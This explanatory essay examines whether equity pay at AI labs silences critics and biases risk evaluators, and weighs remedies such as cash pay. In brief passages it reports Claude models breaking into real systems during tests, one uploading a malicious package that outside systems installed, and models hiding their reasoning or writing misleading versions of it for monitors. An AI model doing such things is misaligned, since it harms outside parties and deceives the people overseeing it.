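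This works well for Anthropic but less well for OpenAI, whose stock he still held. He would profit if frightening people about AI raised the price of every lab, and he might profit if it damaged only Anthropic, since OpenAI is its main competitor. But he criticised OpenAI more severely than Anthropic and suggested a ban on improving models, which would presumably hurt the value of both, so his remaining stake gave him a reason to say less than he did.

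Leaving before his stock vested was a costly signal of sincerity. Suppose 100 researchers are considering posting a warning, half of whom believe it and half of whom want attention. If posting is free, all 100 post and half the warnings are sincere. If posting costs $1 million, perhaps ten of the believers and one of the others still post, so ten of the 11 warnings, or 91 per cent, are sincere.

Giving up money is strong evidence of what someone believes, but sincere people can be wrong. If a sincere warning turns out to be correct one time in five and an insincere one, by luck, one time in ten, then giving up $1 million raises the chance that a warning is correct only from 15 to 19 per cent. Whether the belief is true depends mostly on what the person knows and how well they reason.

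The cost of the signal also depends on what the person believes. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone by the end of the decade should care less about stock that vests until 2030 than an optimist would. This makes Coxon's decision less of a sacrifice to him, but the decision also fits the view he says he holds. Similarly, Kokotajlo expected AGI soon and could have thought money would matter less afterwards. Both men also became famous, which can offset the loss by bringing donations or a new career. But neither could count on that beforehand, and Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether.

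The labs' own records are better evidence of whether a warning is correct than the finances of the person giving it. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests that staff had mistakenly connected to the internet. Gonzales reports that in one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The incidents support Coxon's claim that the labs cannot yet control their models reliably. They are much weaker evidence for his claim about how dangerous future models will be, which no record of past incidents could establish.

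### Critics who kept their jobs

Two current Anthropic employees publicly supported Coxon within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

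Equity has not made it impossible for people to speak. Both men almost certainly held a good deal of Anthropic stock, although their holdings are private, when they posted two months before the company's IPO. Two months earlier, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had signed a letter asking for tools to slow down the automation of AI research.

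These statements were relatively safe to make, however. Anthropic has warned about AI's dangers since it began, and even told investors in its IPO prospectus of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) notes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. An employee who repeats that in stronger words is not contradicting the company. Hubinger went further when he wrote that it lacked a plan, but he did not accuse anyone there of misconduct. Only a more damaging disclosure, such as evidence that managers had hidden a failed safety test, would show whether stock keeps employees quiet when the company wants them to be.

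The harshest criticism came from anonymous sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) appeared on 24 November, three trading days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees who knew what releasing the models could mean feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

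The companies disputed that they would put money first. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

Mills's sources include people outside the two companies, and nobody can check what stock any of them own. But most employees at either company own some, and those at Anthropic could have sold no more than a tenth of it by then. So some sources were willing to tell a reporter things that might lower the value of most of their savings.

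Fear of lowering the share price is probably a minor reason for silence. Suppose an employee has $10 million of unvested stock. If her criticism lowers the price by 0.1 per cent, she loses $10,000. If it raises the chance that the company dismisses her by two percentage points, her expected loss is $200,000. The stock therefore gives her a much stronger reason to keep her job than to protect the share price. The market may not react to criticism at all, and Anthropic's shares rose by about a fifth in the week after Mills's article.

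This would explain why people sign general warnings by name but complain about their own executives anonymously. Confidentiality agreements and loyalty to colleagues would also explain it, even if the labs paid only in cash. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak moderately to the press but express fear in private, which suggests that people adjust what they say rather than stay silent. Former employees can speak more freely, and Andrew Ho criticised the labs' finances under his own name while his OpenAI stock was still locked up.

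The claim that equity silences people is therefore true of OpenAI's exit agreements, at least in Hilton's case, but too strong as a general rule. Ordinary stock seems to affect how much detail people give and whether they give their names. The number of people who have decided to say nothing is unknown because they leave no record.

### What US law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. In 2024, the signatories of the "right to warn" letter objected that these laws were of little use for AI, because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A researcher who discovered that a model was dangerous might therefore have no violation to report.

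California partly closed this gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects an employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the lab has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The lab may not punish the employee for the report or use a contract to prevent it. The largest developers must also give staff a way to report such dangers anonymously inside the company.

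The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Hubinger would probably qualify, but Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably would not. The protection also applies only to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, so it does not cover a post on X.

There is no equivalent federal law specific to AI. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect current and former workers who report AI dangers to regulators or Congress, and would stop companies from making them sign those rights away. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

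Securities law offers some protection in the meantime. The SEC bars companies, including private ones, from obstructing people who want to report possible violations to it, and in July 2024 a group of whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had done so. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public, and OpenAI's will presumably gain it in 2027. The act could cover a researcher who reports that her company has misled investors about a model's safety, but not one who simply thinks the model is too dangerous to build.

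These laws cover how an employer treats someone who speaks out, so they would help a person in Kokotajlo's position more than one in Coxon's. A lab that threatens to take back vested stock from someone who reports a danger to the authorities may be breaking the law, but a researcher who resigns in protest loses unvested stock under the ordinary terms of the contract.

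## Whether people who judge AI risk should hold company stock

Whistleblower laws help employees who report a danger to the authorities, but most judgements about risk stay inside the lab. A few employees test each new model and advise whether it is safe to release, and most of them own stock that would probably fall if they advised against release. In a September 2024 online essay, *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, Adam Scholl argued that nearly everyone whose job is to warn of danger could lose huge sums by doing so, and that labs could avoid this conflict of interest simply by paying those people in cash.

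### What an evaluator stands to lose

Suppose an evaluator owns $20 million of her lab's stock and reports that a new model is too dangerous to release. If the report cuts the share price by 10 per cent, she loses $2 million, while a colleague who does the same job for cash loses nothing. If there is only a one-in-four chance that managers act on the report and the price falls, her expected loss is $500,000. That is far more than most employees risk through the share price when they criticise the company in public, because an evaluator's report can delay a product.

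Stock also gives her a reason to be careful, since an accident would hurt the company. Suppose an accident after release would cut the share price by 60 per cent, and she puts the chance of one at 10 per cent. Releasing the model then costs her 6 per cent of her stock's value on average, or $1.2 million, compared with $2 million for stopping it. Stopping it is better for her financially only if the chance of an accident is above one in six. She might well want to stop it at a much lower risk, because an accident could kill members of the public, and the share price reflects that harm only to the extent that the company pays for it.

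### Objections to cash pay

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had himself suggested a similar policy, described the strongest objection he knew of to paying evaluators in cash instead of stock. If evaluators own as much stock as everyone else, an unfavorable report could cost them a fortune, so their colleagues are more likely to believe it. Colleagues may also accept a painful decision more readily from people they see as part of their group. Greenblatt did not necessarily endorse this argument, and he still concluded that labs should ideally pay evaluators in cash.

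One reply was that a lab should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, then act on the evaluator's estimate regardless of what she sacrificed to give it. On this view, if the lab's response depends on her sacrifice, its risk management has already failed. Greenblatt agreed, but he did not expect labs to have a system that good and thought rules fixed in advance were hard to get right.

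So whether evaluators should hold stock depends on whether they fail to raise alarms or managers fail to act on them. In an invented example, a lab develops ten dangerous models. Evaluators paid in cash object to nine, and managers act on 60 per cent of the objections, so the lab stops 5.4 models on average. Evaluators with stock object to only six, but managers trust them more and act on 80 per cent of the objections, so the lab stops 4.8. The lab would stop more models with stockholding evaluators only if managers acted on more than 90 per cent of their objections.

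A warning from an employee who holds stock is a stronger signal inside the lab than outside it. Inside, an evaluator can tell a meeting that stopping a model will cost her and everyone else in the room money. Outsiders struggle to tell whether a frightening warning hurts a company or advertises it, so they may find a speaker with no stake easier to trust. Jacob Coxon relied on this when he told Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested.

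Another objection is that labs pay in stock partly to save cash. One estimate in the discussion of Scholl's essay put the cost of replacing 1,000 mid-level researchers' stock with cash at $600 million a year. But few of those researchers evaluate risk. At OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million of stock per employee, paying 50 evaluators entirely in cash would cost another $75 million a year, about 0.6 per cent of the company's revenue that year. The lab would also have to define who counts as an evaluator, which it arguably should do anyway, and people might become reluctant to move into or out of the role.

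Recruitment is a harder problem. A lab can offer cash equal to the value of a stock grant when it is granted, but a recruit who expects the stock to rise will value the stock more. An evaluator who took $1 million in cash instead of Anthropic stock in March 2025 would have missed a gain of as much as $23 million by the IPO, before dilution. Able researchers who care about both safety and money might choose to build models instead of evaluating them. The lab could add a cash premium to compensate, but nobody can know beforehand how large it should be.

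### Joe Carlsmith's decision

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced this choice when he left Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder where he had led research on AI risk, and joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he put the chance of AI destroying humanity's future at 10 per cent or more, and that he thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He joined because he thought it might be the best way for him to help, and because he wanted to see from the inside how a frontier lab works.

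Carlsmith also thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, which would presumably destroy much of its stock's value. He listed equity among the things that could distort his judgement. He meant to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable leaving or seeing the stock fall, but acknowledged that some risk remained. In a footnote he noted that people with influence over a lab's safety decisions, unlike those who merely own AI shares, can directly affect how the lab trades safety against the value of its equity.

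Scholl asked him why he was comfortable taking equity at all. Scholl thought anyone in such a job should first make sure they would not lose a fortune by concluding that further training or release was unsafe.

Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real, and that refusing the equity would do much to remove it and let outsiders see that he was free of it. But the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He could give some of it away, and it would also bring him security, the freedom to fund his own projects and the means to help his family. He said he gave weight both to giving money away and to the personal benefits. He decided to accept the equity for now, keep thinking, and give it up later if that came to seem right.

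The weakness of this plan is that the stock may be much harder to give up once its price has risen as steeply as Anthropic's did in 2026. But Carlsmith had a sensible reason to wait, because he did not yet know how much influence he would have. Someone who drafts a document that others can overrule has less need to give up stock than someone who can block a release.

Carlsmith separated several policies that are easy to confuse. The table adds the main difficulty with each.

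| Policy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| No employee holds equity | The lab must find cash for its whole workforce |
| Safety staff get cash, at the same total pay as others | Their managers still hold stock |
| Safety staff get substantially less than others | Good researchers choose other work |
| Colleagues and critics press safety staff to refuse equity | The most conscientious people bear the cost |

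Scholl's essay calls for the second policy. Asking Carlsmith to turn down his stock when Anthropic had not offered him cash instead is closer to the fourth. The worry about driving people out of safety work applies strongly to the third and fourth policies and much less to the second. So someone can think Anthropic should change how it pays evaluators without thinking Carlsmith did wrong.

### An employee's defence of holding stock

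In the same discussion, Drake Thomas, who works on pretraining at Anthropic, defended holding equity. He said his equity did not affect his decisions much and that he could do enough good with the money to justify keeping it. He had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity and expected to donate most of the rest.

Thomas said that when he argued inside Anthropic for things that would cost it money, he did not notice his equity influencing him, and he was not sure he had ever thought about it then. If the value of his stock really drove his decisions, he said, he would also put much more effort into reducing his taxes. He thought social and professional surroundings distorted people's views far more than equity did, and estimated that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily had ten times as much effect on how someone thinks about these questions.

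He accepted that stock pledged to charity still biases its owner, but argued that giving up his own would barely reduce his bias. Other employees had pledged far more to causes like those he supports, so he would want Anthropic to succeed for the charities' sake even if he owned nothing. By 23 November 2026 the staff's pledges and the company's match had grown to about $70 billion in total, so a 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost charities about $7 billion. An evaluator paid in cash who cares about those charities would still have a reason to protect the price.

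Another participant replied that people do not see everything that influences them. Failing to notice a bias is weak evidence that it is absent. Thomas agreed that outsiders should take this possibility seriously and said he was biased in many ways, by his friends, his high-status job and his wish not to hurt people's feelings. He remained confident that equity was a tiny part of his bias.

He may well be right about social pressure, but that is a poor reason to keep the stock. A lab can quickly change how it pays someone, while nobody knows how to stop her colleagues' opinions from influencing her. It makes sense to remove the smaller bias from stock if that is easy, and also to work on the larger one from social pressure.

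Thomas's experience is also weak evidence about evaluators, because his job is to train models and he seldom has to decide whether one is safe. In another discussion, a Google executive who works on safety similarly said that he basically never thought about Google's share price in his ordinary work. But he was very careful when speaking in public, where a mistake could hurt the stock and a good talk could hardly help it. That caution might matter if he had to warn people about a model.

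Others doubted that anyone whose judgement money could sway should have such a job at all. But conflict-of-interest rules are meant for honest people as well as corrupt ones. An evaluator will rarely face a clear choice between her stock and human survival. She is more likely to have ambiguous test results and a deadline, and even an honest person can then talk herself into the convenient interpretation.

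### Stock options and silence at other companies

Nobody has measured how equity affects judgements about AI risk. The closest evidence comes from research on accounting fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) found that employees revealed 19 per cent of the frauds in its sample, more than auditors (14 per cent) or the SEC (6 per cent).

In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) asked whether companies use stock options to keep rank-and-file employees quiet. They studied 784 lawsuits in which shareholders accused 663 companies of misreporting their finances between 1996 and 2011. According to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016), the alleged violations covered 1,243 company-years, and the comparison group was every other company in a database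 of executive pay.

The table shows the average options granted to ordinary staff as a percentage of the company's outstanding shares. Posner (2016) and ProMarket both report these figures.

| Companies | Options granted |
|---|---|
| Not accused | 1.62% |
| Accused, before the alleged misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused, during it | 2.49% |
| Accused, after it | 1.67% |
| Accused, during it, an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
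| Accused, during it, no employee did | 2.44% |

Companies without a whistleblower had granted 78 per cent more options than companies with one. Their staff also held more options in total, worth 6.14 per cent of outstanding shares compared with 3.47 per cent. The 78 per cent measures the difference in options granted, not how much less likely staff with more options were to blow the whistle. The average of 2.49 per cent is higher than both of the figures it should combine, so the two comparisons probably use slightly different samples.

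Buying silence cannot explain most of the gap between accused companies and others, because nearly two thirds of it existed before the alleged misreporting began, when the accused companies were already granting 2.17 per cent. The table shows that the accused companies granted 54 per cent more than companies not accused. Fortune (2017) gives this difference as 14 per cent, which is about how much the accused companies raised their own grants.

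A company that is overstating its profits has another reason to pay in options, because its inflated share price makes them look generous. Call and his colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is circumstantial, since they cannot observe why employees spoke or kept quiet. Richard Sloan agreed in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calling the evidence puzzling in several respects and asking for more research to rule out other explanations. The study could also understate the effect, since its sample would omit any fraud that stayed hidden because options kept everyone at the company quiet.

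Other research is mixed. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* cites a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman in which unrestricted stock reduced whistleblowing. It also gives the counterargument that owners gain in the long run if somebody stops a fraud early. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) suggests that a company's monitors look harder at its accounts when ordinary staff receive a lot of equity, which could offset some of the harm. ProMarket describes a survey of about 42,000 US federal employees in which moral concerns mattered more than personal benefit in decisions to report wrongdoing. Those employees owned no stock in their employer, so the survey cannot show how a large holding would affect such decisions.

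### How far this applies to AI labs

The amounts at AI labs are much larger. At Anthropic's IPO, its options alone came to about 13 per cent of its existing shares, more than twice the level at the companies that avoided whistleblowers. If stock keeps people quiet, these larger amounts are a reason to expect a stronger effect at AI labs. The effect could also be weaker, because an employee who has already sold $10 million of stock can afford to lose her job.

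An evaluator's decision also differs from a fraud whistleblower's. False accounts break the law and directly support the share price, whereas a dangerous model may break no rule, and experts may disagree about whether it is dangerous. An evaluator's job is to report what she finds, while a whistleblower has to go outside normal channels, so stock is unlikely to make an evaluator say nothing. It is more likely to affect how strongly she words a conclusion or how much evidence she wants before recommending a delay, and the fraud studies do not measure either effect.

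The research supports treating the conflict of interest as serious, but gives no usable estimate of how large its effect is. The public criticism by Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks shows that the effect is not overwhelming for everyone.

### Stock options and leaving

The evidence that unvested stock delays resignations is stronger. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) tracks turnover at a large panel of American workplaces after their companies made big option grants to ordinary employees. Annual turnover was about two percentage points lower in the three years after a grant. (The paper's summary gives the quarterly fall as 0.005 per cent, but it must be about 0.5 percentage points to add up to two a year.) If a typical company loses 20 per cent of its staff a year and half its employees receive options, turnover among recipients falls by a fifth.

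The effect appeared only when the stock market had done well since the grant. This suggests that people stayed for their unvested options, which are worth little after a fall. But 87 per cent of the reduction in departures reversed in the fourth year, when most of the options had probably vested. A company with 1,000 employees would have about 60 fewer departures over three years and then about 52 extra ones in the fourth. An earlier version of the paper by Aldatmaz and colleagues found a larger effect at companies that led their markets, as the frontier labs do.

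In *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026) used records of individual employees whose vesting dates were partly random. Option holders' quit rate rose by 88 to 239 per cent shortly after vesting, and the options had delayed departures by three to five months. The effect appeared only in voluntary departures and grew with the value of the options.

Meta released four versions of Muse Spark in under five months in 2026. At that pace, an evaluator who had lost confidence in her employer but waited five months for her stock to vest could see several models released before she left. If colleagues on the same vesting schedule resigned with her, the lab would suddenly lose much of its experience in judging risk.

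Cash pay would avoid this, and it may not make evaluators work less hard. *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (Oyer and Schaefer, 2004) compared the grants that companies make to middle managers with what different theories predict. It rejected the idea that companies grant options to motivate effort, and found that the grants fitted better with a wish to retain people and to attract those who are optimistic about the company. A lab might welcome such optimists in most jobs, but optimism about the company may not be a good trait in an evaluator.

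### Comparing the remedies

The table shows how much the evaluator with $20 million of stock would lose under each arrangement if the price fell by 10 per cent.

| Arrangement | Her own loss |
|---|---|
| Keeps all her stock | $2 million |
| Discloses her holding | $2 million |
| Puts it in a blind trust | Up to $2 million, depending on what the trustee has sold |
| Pledges half to charity | $1 million, and the charities lose at least as much |
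| Sells all vested stock, when half has vested | $1 million |
| Receives equal pay in cash | $0 |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. A lab could state in each safety report how much stock its main authors hold, perhaps in broad bands to protect their privacy. This would help readers decide how far to trust a reassuring conclusion, but it would not change the authors' incentives.

In a blind trust, a trustee manages an evaluator's investments without telling her what he buys or sells. She would still know what she had put in, and her employer would keep granting her stock that she cannot transfer until it vests. The trust therefore helps only once the trustee has sold the lab's shares. The main advantage over having her sell the shares herself is that she cannot use what she knows about unreleased models to time the sales.

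Diversification means selling the stock and buying a spread of other investments. Google's staff can arrange to sell their shares automatically as they vest, but they still have unvested stock, and Google bars them from offsetting that risk by betting against its shares. Anthropic's lock-up delays sales further. An evaluator there with $20 million of fully vested stock could sell 10 per cent of it on the first day of trading and another 35 per cent after the 2026 results. If the price hadn't changed, she would still own $11 million of stock, and a 10 per cent fall would cost her $1.1 million. A broad fund would probably include AI companies too, but she has much less influence over their value than over her employer's.

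Some people have proposed equity that pays out only if AI turns out to be safe and greatly improves the world. Another proposal is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right and then give them a huge prize. That would exclude anyone who needs a salary, and proof of the most serious dangers might come too late for anyone to collect. Rewards can work where a court can settle the facts. Dyck and colleagues found that they affected the detection of frauds against the US government without increasing frivolous lawsuits.

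Cash pay is the only remedy in the table that removes the whole stake at once, and a lab can afford it for a small group. The case for it is strongest for the people who sign off on a model's safety. It is weaker for researchers who study safety but do not decide on releases, because there are more of them and the lab gains less by changing their pay. An evaluator paid in cash may still fear losing her job, a point Carlsmith raised about salaries. A lab could partly address this by guaranteeing evaluators a long period of pay after any dismissal.

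### Outside evaluators

A lab can also ask outsiders to test its models. They have no employee stock, but they depend on the lab for access and often for enough time to do the work. They may also have other conflicts of interest. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the main funder of SaferAI, which rates the labs' safety practices, is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board, and SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. The article acknowledges that SaferAI has issued three downgrades, which suggests its ratings are not simply friendly, but argues that it should still have to disclose such ties.

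This problem could grow as Anthropic's staff give away their stock. Some want to fund AI safety, so the organisations that check the labs may come to rely on donations whose value depends on Anthropic's share price. An outside evaluator who has never owned a share could then lose her funding if the price collapsed.

### What the labs have adopted

No frontier lab appears to have moved its risk evaluators to cash pay. When Scholl published his essay, job listings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still offered equity to safety staff.

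Labs have taken up outside testing more readily than any other remedy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI works with a variety of external testers. But the testers only advise, and OpenAI still decides what to release.

Some people have set their own rules. One Anthropic employee wrote a list of personal commitments, some before joining and others as topics came up later. They include quitting if the company severely or wilfully violates its safety policy, and not counting pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. Such promises are easy to make, but outsiders cannot check whether the person keeps them.

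A few people at the top also have no stake or face limits on how they vote. Sam Altman reportedly owns no equity in OpenAI, though this is not a rule for others. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are meant to have no stake, and according to an Anthropic employee they receive reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before its release. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation as of March 2025, which Thomas obtained and published, gives the chief executive a second vote when the board is tied, except on matters where he has a conflict of interest. Owning stock alone would probably not count as a conflict, since every shareholder gains from a higher price.

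The people who receive an evaluator's report usually have far more money at stake than she does. Each of Anthropic's founders held about $19.5 billion of stock at the IPO price, so a 10 per cent fall would cost each of them nearly $2 billion, a thousand times the evaluator's loss. Even if they keep their promise to give 80 per cent away, each would lose about $400 million on the rest. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that critics expect the listing to test the company's commitment to putting safety ahead of commercial success.

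Paying evaluators in cash would therefore make their advice more trustworthy without making managers more likely to follow it. One critic of Anthropic's governance proposed that a member of the company's alignment team report directly to the trust. The trust would employ this person, who would own no equity, and Anthropic could not dismiss them. But the critic doubted that the trustees would use the reports enough, because trustees work part-time and have little expertise in AI safety.
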